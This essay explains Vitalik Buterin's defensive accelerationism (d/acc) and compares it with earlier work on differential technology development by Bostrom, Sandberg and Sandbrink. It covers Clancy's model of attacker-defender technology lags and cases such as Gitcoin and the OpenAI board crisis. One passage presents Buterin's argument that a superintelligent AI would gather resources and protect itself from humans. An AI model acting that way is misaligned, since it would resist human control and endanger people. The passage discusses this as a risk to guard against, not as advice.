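# Defensive accelerationism (d/acc) as a version of differential technology development

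## The background to d/acc

Defensive accelerationism, or d/acc, is a philosophy of technology that Vitalik Buterin set out in a November 2023 essay. Buterin co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain (a record that many computers keep jointly so that no single owner controls it). He advises speeding up technologies that make people easier to protect ahead of those that make them easier to attack, and he wants the protection to work without a powerful central body. The "d" stands for defense, decentralization, democracy and differential. "Differential" refers to differential technology development, an older principle that researchers at Oxford had worked on since the early 2000s. The "/acc" comes from effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement whose members want technology in general to advance faster.

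### The differential principle, 2002 and 2022

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "differential technological development", though, as the physicist Michael Nielsen (2024) points out, not the concept. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom discussed events that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently cripple its prospects. He argued that a technology with large commercial potential probably can't be stopped, at least in a world of many independent powers with limited surveillance, and at least if the technology needs neither rare materials nor big factories. A leaky ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on tiny machines that copy themselves in the natural environment could be fatal. Bans are therefore least reliable in some of the cases where failure would do the most harm.

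Bostrom argued that people can influence how fast technologies arrive and possibly in what order. He proposed "differential technological development", which he defined as "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies". Among the beneficial ones, he cared most about "those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". For nanotechnology, this meant deploying defenses before many independent powers could attack, since a secret that many people share is very hard to contain. For biotechnology, it meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. He also wanted to speed up surveillance and superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual work), both of which Buterin would treat very differently.

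*Differential Technology Development: Speeding up to slow down disasters?*, a chapter by Bostrom's Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg, reviews nearly twenty historical attempts to restrict technologies. American export controls on encryption in the 1990s largely failed because algorithms and code cross borders so easily. The 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons has mostly held, though few states seem to want such weapons anyway. Sandberg concludes that bans can work when the equipment is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, or when one body decides and enforces. They tend to fail against anything cheap, light and desirable, and none of those he reviewed was completely effective. Because Sandberg picked the cases, they cannot give a failure rate, but they do support Bostrom's narrower claim about small, hard-to-monitor technologies.

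Sandberg also argues that technologies often arrive in an accidental order. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and if they had come first, they could have prevented the great epidemics in the New World. This thought experiment suggests that a different order was possible, but it doesn't show whether anyone could have brought it about on purpose.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues addressed *Differential technology development* (2022) to the field of responsible innovation, which tries to foresee and shape the social effects of research while it is under way. They argued that the field had mostly looked at technologies one at a time and so had neglected how one technology can lower the risk from another. They proposed a principle that calls for "leveraging risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing". A government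 might delay a risky technology, or it might speed up defenses against it, safety technologies that modify it (such as carbon capture on a coal plant), or substitutes that do the same job with less danger. The paper's example of people deliberately changing the timing is clean energy.

The principle only helps if someone can predict what a technology will do and then change when it arrives. Sandbrink and four colleagues found that both are "sometimes viable", and their claims became more modest over time. In their revision of 3 December 2023, they replaced "principle" with "consideration" and warned that the approach does not replace broader governance. The peer-reviewed article, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), does not use the old name at all. When they announced the first version, Sandbrink and colleagues said that the concept had been discussed widely, but within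 a limited community. Buterin found it in the writings of effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and he pointed his readers to the 2022 paper.

Defense is usually measured by the offense-defense balance, which compares how easy it is to attack with how easy it is to protect against attack. A technology, or a whole world, is defense-favoring when protecting is easier than attacking. Bostrom classed developments that help both sides equally as neutral for security, unless a responsible country makes them first. Sandberg gives the example of the Mohists, followers of the philosopher Mo Zi in China's Warring States era. They tried to talk rulers out of invading their neighbors. They also developed and spread knowledge of defensive warfare and went to the aid of cities under attack, aiming to make aggressive war impractical even for rulers who still wanted it.

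### Autumn 2023

Buterin wrote when the argument about the speed of technology had become loud and rather personal. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on his firm's website on 16 October 2023. Andreessen (2023) argued that economic growth comes only from population, natural resources and technology, and that only technology can sustain it because populations are shrinking and resources are limited. He trusted markets to direct technology, citing the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture only about 2 percent of the economic value it produces and the rest flows to society. He called the combination of markets and technology the "techno-capital machine", a term he borrowed from the philosopher Nick Land, and wanted people to accelerate it deliberately. He wrote that any slowing of AI would cost lives,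 and he called the deaths that an unbuilt AI could have prevented "a form of murder". His list of enemy ideas included "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics" and the precautionary principle.

Nordhaus's figure does not support so broad a conclusion. It estimates how the gains from an innovation divide between its creator and everyone else. It does not show whether markets choose the right innovations or how much damage some of them do to bystanders, and Buterin would disagree with Andreessen on these points.

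The manifesto's list of "patron saints" begins with two pseudonymous accounts from the e/acc movement, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord. Buterin describes e/acc as essentially an appreciation of the enormous benefits of technological progress and a wish to have them sooner. On the other side, people in AI safety worried that advanced AI could escape human control, and some wanted to pause its development. Buterin thought the AI safety camp had a problem with its message, because it told developers "you should just stop" while e/acc told them "you're already a hero just the way you are", which he thought they clearly found more appealing.

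The crisis at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, came next. The company could raise money from investors, but a non-profit board governed it and could block dangerous moves. On Friday 17 November the board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The only reason it gave, as O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press, was that a review had found that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications" with the directors. *Sam Altman has been reinstated as OpenAI CEO* (Mollman, 2023) recounts how surprised investors raced to bring him back and how the company announced a deal for his return late the following Tuesday. By then, nearly all the staff had signed a letter threatening to quit. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a later account, the signatories included Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had helped to document Altman's conduct. Semafor reported that a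 week after Altman's return the board had still given the public no fuller explanation.

Buterin saw this as a lesson in how not to guard against dangerous AI. He thought the structure looked well-intentioned but was in practice "an abject failure", because it had centralized power in "an undemocratic and unaccountable board of five people" who acted on secret information. (Five is correct only if it includes Greg Brockman, the chairman, who lost his own board seat that day; *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023), a blog post from the same day, mentions four other directors.) He saw the same fault in many other plans to save the world, which give a few people extreme and opaque power in the hope that they will use it wisely.

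The episode supports part of that, since the directors' silence cost them the trust of their staff. But their power was far from extreme, as employees and investors undid the decision within five days. The episode is also a doubtful example of a dispute over safety. Buterin, writing less than a week after the deal, linked the dispute to arguments over superintelligence and over whether OpenAI was moving too fast. Later reports put more weight on trust. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) describes a long power struggle, and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the company's $175 million start-up fund.

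### Buterin's answer

Buterin (2023) replied to Andreessen on 27 November with *My techno-optimism*, an essay of about 10,000 words. He had created Ethereum when he was 19, and by 2023 it was the second most valuable blockchain. He therefore had a large stake in new technology and years of experience building systems that nobody is supposed to own.

Buterin summed up the debate in three pictures. Opponents of technology see safety behind us and dystopia ahead. Accelerationists see dangers behind and utopia ahead. In his own picture the dangers also lie behind, but several paths lead forward, some good and some bad. He therefore thought that direction matters as well as speed, and he did not believe that pursuing profit would by itself lead in the right direction.

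Buterin mostly agrees with Andreessen about the speed of technological progress. His main evidence is a chart of life expectancy over the last century, in which the overall rise is far larger than the dips from the two world wars, the Spanish flu and the Great Leap Forward. He infers that even a decade of delay does enormous harm. He thinks American drug regulators are far too slow, and cites the late approvals of Covid tests and malaria vaccines. He adds that arguments against growth have themselves done harm, as when the "limits to growth" thesis of the 1970s helped to inspire China's one-child policy and forced sterilizations in India. He also considers it risky to slow even one sector of an economy, because the sectors depend on one another. For these reasons he is "very uneasy about arguments to slow down technology or human progress".

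The first complication is climate change, which Buterin accepts could kill more people than major wars. He is optimistic because humanity has dealt with such problems before. London's air is far cleaner than in the Great Smog of 1952, the ozone layer is recovering, and solar power has become cheap. Often, he writes, version N of our technology causes a problem and version N+1 fixes it. Andreessen would agree, but Buterin credits these fixes to deliberate effort, not to the "techno-capital machine". They took treaties such as the Montreal Protocol and decades of public concern that moved engineers and governments to act.

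The life-expectancy chart is good evidence against slowing all technology, but much weaker evidence about any one technology, because it combines the effects of all of them and can only record disasters that people survived. The environmental repairs have a similar limit, since each came after the damage had begun. Bostrom argued in 2002 that trial and error cannot protect people from a risk that would leave no survivors to learn from it.

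Buterin makes an exception for AI because he sees it as a new type of mind that may overtake our own. He compares its arrival to humans surpassing monkeys rather than to the printing press or the airplane, though he grants that pessimists about those technologies were wrong. His first concern is extinction. He argues that a superintelligent system, whatever its final goal, will probably achieve it better by gathering resources, which the Earth is full of, and by securing its own safety, which humans threaten. He cites a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers put the chance that AI will kill everyone at 5 to 10 percent on average. These estimates are opinions on a question where nobody has a track record, and Buterin himself calls the argument speculative. He claims only that it has survived more than a decade of scrutiny and deserves at least some worry.

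He has two further reasons that don't depend on the extinction argument. The first is that people might survive as the pets of much cleverer machines. The second is that AI could help tyrants keep control. Rulers of large empires could never watch everywhere at once, but AI that sifts surveillance data could remove that limit. He fears that if a company of 500 people can serve over a hundred million customers, a political elite of 500 could use similar tools to hold down a country. Respondents to his online polls seem to have had a similar fear, since they preferred delaying a dangerous technology by ten years to letting anyone monopolize it. He was also uneasy about e/acc supporters' enthusiasm for weapons, because they seemed to him to assume that the strongest military power will always be one of the good guys.

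He presented d/acc to e/acc supporters as a more selective form of their own view, and to effective altruists as "a re-branding" of differential technology development with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. His message to developers was to keep building, and to build profitable things, but to choose much more carefully what to build.

The first press response was warm. In *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*, published in *Fortune*'s cryptocurrency newsletter, Roberts (2023) praised Buterin for arguing without contempt for his opponents and for his insight, in a passage on OpenAI's board, into the trouble with small councils of elite decision-makers. The newsletter was a friendly venue, and Roberts wrote more about Buterin's tone than about whether the plan would work.

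## How the 2023 essay ties defense to decentralization

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin claims that a world where protection is easy will be freer as well as safer. If he is right, people can reduce the dangers of new technology without first putting somebody powerful in charge of it. All of d/acc depends on this link between defense and freedom, which is weaker in some cases than in others.

### What counts as an attack

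Buterin judges technologies by the offense-defense balance. He defines "attack" broadly, as any action that goes against other people's interests and that they feel they must react to. Invasions, thefts from digital wallets and lies that spread online all count. He adds that some technologies let people defend themselves without relying on large central bodies.

The definition covers both vaccines and web browsers, but it is too broad. A baker who opens a shop across the street from another baker acts against the other's interests, and the other will surely feel a need to react. A reporter who exposes a fraud does the same to the fraudster. Few people want technology that protects bakers from competition or fraudsters from the press. Later in the essay, Buterin describes defense more narrowly, as protecting well-meaning people from badly intentioned ones or, in some cases, from nature. This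 excludes protection against the baker and the reporter, but somebody has to decide who means well, and he doesn't want a central authority to decide that.

In the follow-up essay *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) offered a test that avoids some of this trouble. He wants tools that are by nature better at building and protecting than at destroying. Anyone can apply this test to a tool without judging its owner's character, since an air filter, for example, makes a poor weapon no matter who owns it.

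Buterin expects easy defense to make people safer, since fewer people die, conflict destroys less wealth and people waste less time on fighting. He also expects it to help open governments that respect freedom survive, a benefit he thinks people tend to overlook. In 2025 he explained that where defense is hard, he expects a period of war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest. Somebody may also pose as a protector and stay in power permanently. Where defense is easy, a small or loosely governed community can resist a stronger neighbor and carry on as before.

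### Mountains and steppe

Buterin's evidence for the second benefit comes mostly from geography. Switzerland gives large powers to its provinces, the cantons, and settles major decisions by referendum, and many of its people don't know who the president is. He attributes its survival in a dangerous part of the world mainly to excellent political strategy and its mountains.

Buterin also points to Zomia, the highlands of mainland Southeast Asia and surrounding regions. In *The Art of Not Being Governed*, the political scientist James C. Scott argued that many of the peoples there had fled the valley kingdoms and chosen to live without a state. Buterin contrasts Zomia with the Eurasian steppe, which he calls "the exact opposite of a governance utopia" because its open grasslands offer nowhere to hide. The historian Sarah Paine draws a similar contrast between maritime powers, which water protects,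 and continental powers. Buterin concludes that people do best where voluntary trade is easy and invasion is difficult, as in Switzerland and the island states. In a 2024 interview about the essay with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organization, he described technology as a way to make the world more like mountains and rivers and less like the steppe.

These cases are suggestive, but Buterin chose them to illustrate a point, and other cases go the other way. Afghanistan's mountains have worn down one invader after another without producing liberal government. Denmark is flat, and Germany occupied it within a day in 1940, yet it is one of the freest countries in the world. Its safety since then has come from an alliance, a rather centralized political arrangement. A proper test would compare many countries by terrain and form of government, and separate the effect of mountains from the effects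 of wealth, neighbors and trade.

Zomia is weaker evidence than Switzerland. Historians of the region have questioned how much of the hill peoples' way of life was a deliberate attempt to escape the state. Scott himself limited his argument to the time before about 1950, when governments could not yet easily reach the hills by road or air. That limit fits Buterin's wider argument in one respect, because it means that technology can remove defensive barriers as well as create them. But Buterin acknowledges that people beyond a government's reach are not necessarily free. He discusses the Chinese proverb that the sky is high and the emperor is far away, and writes that distance weakens a bad emperor but also leaves room for local strongmen to steal and oppress.

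### Paying to take money away

Foreign armies are only one kind of threat. Buterin's other evidence concerns harm that members of a community do to one another, and it comes from his own work with Gitcoin Grants, a program that funds public goods around Ethereum. (A public good is something that benefits everyone whether or not they pay, so that markets supply too little of it.)

Gitcoin Grants uses quadratic funding, in which organizers divide a pool of sponsors' money among projects based on the small donations each one receives. In the simplest version, the organizers take the square root of each donation to a project, add the roots together and square the total. A project that receives $1 from each of 100 people has a claim of $10,000, while one that receives $100 from a single person has a claim of only $100. The organizers then shrink all the claims to fit the pool. The method favors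 projects with many supporters over those that rely on a rich patron.

In round 4, in early 2020, some of the highest earners were Twitter influencers whom part of the community disliked. Buterin's review of the round, which HackerNoon reposted, followed one of these accounts, @antiprosynth, whose match from the pool ended at $11,316, about as much as the Ethereum information site EthHub received. Buterin asked whether tweeting was a public good or a public bad. Donors could signal that a project did good but not that it did harm, and he observed that a perfectly neutral system of this kind would fund both sides of a war.

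He therefore proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding. *Negative votes in quadratic funding* presents negative contributions as a natural extension of quadratic funding. Quadratic voting, an older method, already lets a person cast n votes for or against something at a cost of n², and he applied the same idea to donations. Suppose ten opponents each put $1 against the project with 100 supporters. The square roots of their contributions count as negative, so the total falls from 100 to 90 and the claim falls from $10,000 to $8,100. The opponents have spent $10 to reduce the claim by $1,900, and the other projects share the gain.

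In round 5, Gitcoin let donors cast negative votes on media projects but not on technical ones. "Lots of people hated it," Buterin wrote in 2023. *Crypto Trends 20 April 2020* (2020), a weekly digest, noted a lot of discussion about the experiment and reminded readers that grant recipients are real people. Gitcoin conceded in a later summary of the round that negative voting "didn't fare well". Buterin reported in HackerNoon's *reviewing the gitcoin grants round 5* that @antiprosynth's income fell from $13,813 to $5,350 between the rounds. Negative votes may explain some of the drop, but we can't tell from these figures because Gitcoin had also changed its matching formula.

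Buterin saw a general pattern in this small quarrel. Crowds are fairly good at rewarding what they like, but they easily go wrong when they respond to what they dislike, and mob justice is the standard example of decentralized government failing. Even very democratic organizations therefore often leave discipline to a central board. Harm pushes a community toward centralization because somebody has to judge it and people don't trust the crowd to do so.

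Buterin accepts that an insult or a repellent lifestyle can cause real pain, and that some people might even prefer a punch. He still thinks a society does better to tolerate "certain kinds of weirdos and jerks" than to try to agree on which offenses to punish. For harms too serious to tolerate, he turns to defensive tools. If computers are more secure, governments have less need to invade people's privacy or resort to shady diplomacy to catch each hacker. If people have good personal tools for blocking accounts and spotting scams, they have less reason to fight over censorship. Faster vaccines leave less reason to go after people who spread a disease.

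Each of these tools protects people without anyone having to judge who is dangerous. A good lock stops any thief, so a homeowner doesn't need a court, a board or a vote of the neighbors to decide who the thieves are. Each household can also install one on its own. Buterin admits that this approach doesn't work everywhere, since nobody wants a world in which everyone has to wear body armor.

The argument is good, but Gitcoin is an odd illustration of it. The dispute was over how a group spent its common funds, so no personal tool could have solved it. Anyone who disliked @antiprosynth could already block the account, but that did nothing to stop the match. The episode shows how unpopular collective punishment can be, at least when it takes money from named people in a small community, but it doesn't show that defensive tools could have replaced the punishment. Buterin also praises Community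 Notes, the feature on X (formerly Twitter) that lets users attach corrections to misleading posts. There, a crowd responds to something negative, and he thinks it does so well. This suggests that the design of the rules may matter more than he allows when he blames human psychology.

### Four domains

Buterin sorts defensive technology into four domains. He first separates the world of atoms from the world of bits. He divides the world of atoms by scale, separating ordinary physical defense from defense against germs and, later on, nanotechnology. He divides the world of bits by how hard it is to agree, in principle, who the attacker is.

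| Domain | World | What sets it apart | An attack in this domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical defense | Atoms | Large scale | An invasion, or the collapse of supply chains in a war |
| Biological defense | Atoms | Microscopic scale | A pandemic, natural or engineered |
| Cyber defense | Bits | Reasonable people easily agree who the attacker is | A hacker who breaks into a digital wallet |
| Info defense | Bits | Reasonable people disagree about who the attacker is | Misinformation |

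How decentralized a digital defense can be depends partly on whether people agree about who the attacker is. Everyone agrees that a person breaking into a wallet is a criminal, so a programmer can write the protection once and each user can run it alone. If people disagree about who is lying, some group has to form a judgment first. Buterin accepts this and calls info defense "inherently more collective" than cyber defense. He puts scams in between, because people agree about them more readily than about politics but less readily than about hackers.

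Some technologies fit the scheme badly. Nuclear weapons favor offense, but Buterin considers nuclear power neutral between offense and defense and beneficial in other ways. He notes that some technologies may play different roles over different periods. He also concedes that critics could justly accuse him of "shoehorning" when he classifies certain social tools as defensive. His example is pol.is, a program that finds points of agreement between groups that otherwise disagree. It helps well-meaning people reach decisions rather than protecting anyone from an attacker, so he suggests calling it "democracy acceleration" instead. These problems don't worry him much, because people also disagree about whether high taxes reduce or increase freedom without giving up the idea of freedom.

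The comparison with freedom is fair for unclear cases, but the scheme also has a gap. Buterin asks who the attacker is only in the world of bits, although people often disagree about this in the world of atoms too. Both sides in a war usually claim to be defending themselves, and an anti-missile system that protects a city can also protect an army advancing on another city. Buterin is clearly aware of the difficulty, since he distrusts the e/acc enthusiasm for weapons and prefers sturdy infrastructure to military hardware, but his classification doesn't account for it.

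### The castle problem

In the opening of his 2025 essay, Buterin mentions castles, the most awkward case for his theory, in half a sentence. He wants defense as in Switzerland and Zomia, "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". A castle favors defense about as clearly as any technology could, since it lets a few people hold out against many. Yet people associate castles with lords, and hardly anyone would call feudalism a free society.

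A castle made its lord safer from his king and from other lords, but the peasants around it could shelter inside only if he opened the gate. A country full of castles had less power at the center than one where the king could march wherever he liked, though that power spread only to people who could afford a castle.

Defenses protect whoever holds them, whether a canton, a baron or a dictator. Modern surveillance is a harder case than the castle. Under Buterin's broad definition, a protest is an attack on a regime, because it goes against the regime's interests and the regime feels a need to react. The cameras that help the police find the protesters are then defensive. He clearly doesn't mean this, and elsewhere he treats such surveillance as one of the worst dangers of AI. But only his commitment to spreading power, not the idea of easy defense, rules it out.

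Buterin wrote in 2025 that there is an "inherent tie" between defense and decentralization. His specific claim is that decentralized, democratic or liberal systems do best where defense is easy and suffer most where it is hard. This describes what such systems need to survive, but it doesn't follow that easy defense will create them, and castles are evidence that it may not. The weaker claim about survival is still useful, and it is the one the Swiss example supports, because the mountains explain how the cantons lasted but not why the Swiss chose to govern themselves through cantons.

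d/acc has two separate requirements, defense and decentralization, and Buterin describes what he expects if people drop one of them. If they spread power but neglect defense, they may avoid a world dictatorship, but they live with a constant risk of catastrophe or of a self-appointed protector. If they build defenses but let a central body run them, that body can itself become the danger. Buterin's example is the Covid pandemic, which he notes may have been caused by research that major governments funded. He also notes that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. The delay is the better evidence, since the origin of the virus remains in dispute. It shows that one authority's mistake can affect everyone at once, but not that scattered groups would have done better on vaccines or hospital beds.

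### Safety from a head start

One argument against Buterin's link between defense and decentralization comes from economic theory rather than history. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (2024), Matt Clancy, then a research fellow at the large grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked whether faster science is still good if it also helps terrorists engineer viruses. He argues in an appendix that faster science may make people safer because large organizations get new technology before small ones do.

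New technologies start out expensive and get cheaper, so governments and big companies can use them first. At its peak, the American atomic bomb project used about 0.1% of the country's workers and 0.2% of its output, and only states have ever built such weapons. Most people don't want to commit mass murder, so groups that do are usually small and have to recruit in secret. People defending against them can hire openly, raise money and ask experts around the world to criticize their work. Defenders should therefore have newer tools than attackers.

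Clancy turns this into a small model. The world has a stock of technological capabilities that grows by a fraction g every year. A share s of the capabilities are safe and a share o are offensive. Large organizations can use every new capability at once, and everyone else has to wait T years. If the stock begins at A₀, large organizations have A = (1+g)^t × A₀ capabilities in year t. Small groups have what the large ones had T years earlier, which is a = (1+g)^(t−T) × A₀. Dividing A by a leaves (1+g)^T. Clancy assumes that only small groups use the offensive capabilities, while society defends itself with everything that large organizations have, so:

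safe capabilities ÷ offensive capabilities = sA ÷ oa = (s/o) × (1+g)^T

The appendix gives no values for g or T, so the ones used here are illustrative. With growth of 2 percent a year and a lag of 20 years, (1.02)^20 is about 1.49, so the defenders' ratio is about 1.49 times s/o. (Clancy uses 20 years elsewhere for a different lag, the typical gap between a scientific discovery and the technology that comes from it.) With growth of 4 percent, the multiplier rises to about 2.19. Faster science improves the ratio whatever the values of s and o.

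If science yields three offensive capabilities for every safe one, a multiplier of 1.49 still leaves the defenders outnumbered by about two to one, so the multiplier alone doesn't ensure safety. The model also counts all capabilities equally, although a single engineered plague could matter more than any number of useful gadgets. Clancy kept the argument out of the main report because he thought its effect was probably small.

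He then asks what happens if AI gives small groups a fraction x of the capabilities that they would otherwise have to wait for. They now have a + x(A−a), and dividing through by A gives:

safe capabilities ÷ offensive capabilities = s ÷ (o × [(1−x)/(1+g)^T + x])

With x at one half, and with the same growth and lag as before, the bracket comes to 0.336 + 0.5, or about 0.84, and the multiplier falls from 1.49 to about 1.20. One can check the formula at its ends. If x is 0 it returns to 1.49, and if x is 1 the head start has gone and the multiplier is exactly 1. (At least one copy of the appendix has a 1 in place of the final x, but then the formula would no longer agree with the first one when x is 0.)

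This is awkward for d/acc, because safety here comes from unequal access to technology. Anything that gives everyone new technology sooner raises x and shrinks the defenders' lead. Clancy also doubts that small groups can match the best defenses. He notes that scattered attempts to make homemade Covid vaccines seem to have either involved sizable groups of experts, used less advanced techniques or worked less well.

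But the result depends on the assumption that only small groups attack, and Buterin fears large ones at least as much. If a small community has to defend itself against a large organization, the community has sa safe capabilities and the organization has oA offensive ones, so the multiplier inverts to 1/1.49, or about 0.67. Faster science now makes the defenders worse off. If AI gives the community half of what it lacks, the multiplier rises to about 0.84. The same leak that helps a terrorist against a government also helps a village against one, so a person's view of it will depend largely on whether the terrorist or the government seems the more likely attacker.

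In the model's terms, Buterin would like to avoid the choice by keeping x high for protective tools and low for dangerous ones. If every safe capability reached everybody at once while the offensive ones still took 20 years, an ordinary community would have the full multiplier of 1.49 against terrorists without asking a large organization for help. Against a large organization, its multiplier would be 1 instead of 0.67. This is the most favorable version of d/acc, and it depends on people being able to keep the two kinds of technology apart.

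Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can ever "separate the lions from the lambs". He thought that military secrets last perhaps half a decade and that any attempt to divide useful from harmful subjects would fail within about a decade. Clancy replies that a few years might be quite valuable if AI is about to transform society. That is a reasonable answer for someone who needs more time, but Buterin hopes for a world that stays easy to defend.

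### Whether one strong defense makes up for a weak one

Even if the separation works in some domains, it may fail in others. Engineered viruses look like the worst case, and the 80,000 Hours interviewer asked Buterin about domains where attackers have the advantage. He replied that one such domain is not a failure in itself, because domains that favor defense can compensate for it, as he said had happened many times in the past. Cannons ended the protection of castles, but he wasn't sure that physical warfare as a whole favors attackers more today than it did a thousand years ago.

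One reader of the interview objected that strong cyber defense doesn't seem to help against a plague, and that good vaccines don't stop hackers. The same reader thought physical warfare obviously favors attackers today if one counts nuclear weapons.

The cannon example covers only part of the question because cannons and castles belong to the same domain. An army that wants to conquer a country has to break through the walls, feed its soldiers and then hold the land against people who resent it. If breaking walls becomes easier, strong defenses at another stage can still stop the conquest. Defenders can compensate in this way whenever an attacker has to succeed at several stages in a row. If there are three stages and the attacker has a 10 percent chance at each, the chance of succeeding at all three is 0.1 percent, and reducing the chance at any one stage to zero makes the attack impossible.

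Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible can choose one route and ignore the others. If an attacker can try three independent routes, each with a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 27 percent. Perfect defenses on two of the routes still leave a 10 percent chance on the third. Cyber defense may help a little against biological attacks, for example by keeping the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses out of the wrong hands, but it can't treat anyone once an infection is spreading.

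No country can reliably stop a large nuclear attack, and attackers have been held back since 1945 mostly by fear of retaliation. The threat of retaliation can therefore prevent some attacks that defenses can't stop, provided the victim knows whom to threaten. But Buterin points out in *My techno-optimism* that someone can release an artificial plague without anybody being able to tell who made it.

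## What d/acc adds to and drops from earlier versions

In 2002, Bostrom considered a similar problem involving tiny machines instead of viruses, and his answer relied on powerful states. In his scenario, a leading laboratory has just built an assembler, a device that can make a wide range of objects with atomic precision. Designs for self-copying machines that could destroy the biosphere are already on the internet, other laboratories will soon have assemblers, and the weapon is much easier to build than a reliable defense. Bostrom argued that the only option is to keep assemblers from spreading until somebody has deployed the defense. He hoped that most countries would accept temporary limits and thorough monitoring. A coalition would pressure the others and, if everything else failed, use force against them, though it might owe compensation to people who had no part in their leaders' decisions.

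Buterin would have little trust in such a coalition. He and Bostrom agree, though, that nobody should try to stop technology altogether, and Bostrom counted a permanent halt as an existential disaster in itself.

### Three versions side by side

The table compares Bostrom's paper of 2002, the paper that Sandbrink and colleagues published in 2022, and *My techno-optimism* (2023).

| Question | 2002 | 2022 | 2023 (d/acc) |
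|---|---|---|---|
| What should people speed up? | Beneficial technologies, above all those that reduce the hazards of others | Defensive, safety and substitute technologies | Technologies that make protection easier without a central body |
| What should they slow? | Dangerous technologies, with force as a last resort | Risk-increasing technologies, case by case | Risky superintelligence, with no specific plan |
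| What is the danger? | Extinction, or a disaster that permanently cripples humanity's prospects | Harm from technology in general, including climate change and catastrophes | Extinction, permanent dictatorship and rule by machines, but also theft and fraud |
| Who should act? | Mainly states, alone or together | Government funders, regulators, philanthropists and companies | Developers first, with governments in reserve |
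| Does it matter who controls the protection? | Somewhat: responsible countries should lead, and the public should be able to watch the watchers | Not as part of the principle | Yes, it is a requirement |

A permanent world tyranny would also fit Bostrom's definition of an existential disaster, so he and Buterin differ more over the remedy than over the danger. Buterin was vague about slowing technology, while the Oxford authors became a little firmer. In 2022 they wrote that it may be beneficial to "delay" risk-increasing technologies, and in their revision, posted six days after Buterin's essay, they changed this to "delay or halt".

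Buterin gives governments a fallback role in *My techno-optimism*. He tells libertarians that d/acc supporters will accept government intervention today, at least if cultural intervention doesn't work, to prevent a much worse loss of freedom later.

### Five technologies

All three versions favor ordinary vaccines. In the 2022 scheme, a vaccine is a defensive technology because it lowers the risk from a virus without changing the virus. Sandberg points out that researchers have also proposed vaccines that use a live virus to spread by themselves among wild animals, and that these bring biosecurity risks of their own. He suggests delivery without a virus as a safer substitute. Buterin wants vaccines that anyone can inspect and many places can make, and he complained in 2025 that the leading ones are proprietary.

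Solar panels are a substitute in the 2022 scheme. Sandberg writes that people developed solar power explicitly to replace fossil fuels, at first because they feared that these would run out and later because of pollution and climate change. Under Swanson's law, the price of a panel falls by about 20 percent each time the total number shipped doubles. Ten doublings therefore cut the price by about 89 percent, so people who buy expensive early panels help make later ones cheaper. Panels do little against the extinction risks that most worried Bostrom, so by his test they are welcome but not urgent.

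Buterin also values solar power and batteries because they spread control over energy and make communities harder to disable. A household can run a panel on its own roof, but control over manufacturing is less spread out, since most panels come from very large factories, mainly in China. If those factories stopped shipping, panels already on roofs would keep working, whereas imported fuel would run out once deliveries stopped.

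Nuclear power is harder to classify. D/acc treats it as a neutral technology and gives it no special priority. By the 2022 definition, a reactor is a substitute, since it does the work of a coal plant with far lower emissions. But a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, so the same program may lower one risk and raise another. Under Bostrom's rule about neutral technologies, whether to favor a reactor would depend on which country was building it. Buterin's requirement of decentralization counts against a large reactor, because one operator controls the power supply of a whole region.

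Research on AI alignment tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. It is a safety technology because it modifies the dangerous technology itself. Sandberg calls the case for speeding it up very clear, because disaster seems likely if powerful AI arrives before anyone knows how to make it safe. Buterin is less enthusiastic. In *My techno-optimism* he mentions alignment research as something developers can do but adds that it lacks economic incentives, and he puts more hope in AI tools that keep a person involved at every step. His fear that a small elite could use AI to hold down a country also suggests a deeper reservation, since that elite would need AI that does exactly what it intends. Alignment research could succeed by Sandberg's standard and still help the elite, unless someone also settles whose intentions the AI should serve.

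The widest disagreement is over surveillance. In a later work, Bostrom imagined a world in which everybody wears a "freedom tag", a successor to the ankle tags that some countries use instead of prison. It continuously uploads encrypted video and audio, which machines interpret in real time. The scenario was hypothetical, but his reasoning from 2002 supports something like it. He thought there was a strong initial case for pursuing surveillance "as vigorously as possible" because it makes rules easier to enforce. The tag would count as defensive in the 2022 scheme by Sandbrink and colleagues, because it lowers the risk from a homemade virus without changing the virus. An objector would have to appeal to something outside the scheme, which they allow for. Buterin quotes the scenario as an example of the extreme central control he opposes. He would still reject the tag, though it may well be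 defensive, because it gives control to whoever runs the machines.

### What Buterin added

Earlier writers had noticed the problem of concentrated power. In a footnote, Bostrom conceded that dictators could use surveillance, and he recommended the writer David Brin's idea of two-way transparency, in which citizens can watch the agencies that watch them. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which the explainer *Differential technology development* quotes, he wrote that it matters "by whom, and in what context" a technology is developed. Buterin made the spread of power a condition, so he would look for another kind of protection where Bostrom would accept a dangerous one and look for safeguards.

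Buterin also has a longer list of possible attackers. Bostrom worried about "rogue nations", hate groups and eventually lone psychopaths, and he trusted responsible governments to restrain them. Buterin includes governments, along with the companies that build and run technology. He wants tools that work without the assumption that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". One worry is the choke point, a part of a system that everything passes through, which lets whoever runs it watch, refuse or cut off users. Defense can create choke points. For example, the need to filter spam has made it very hard to run an independent mail server, and a few large providers now handle most email traffic.

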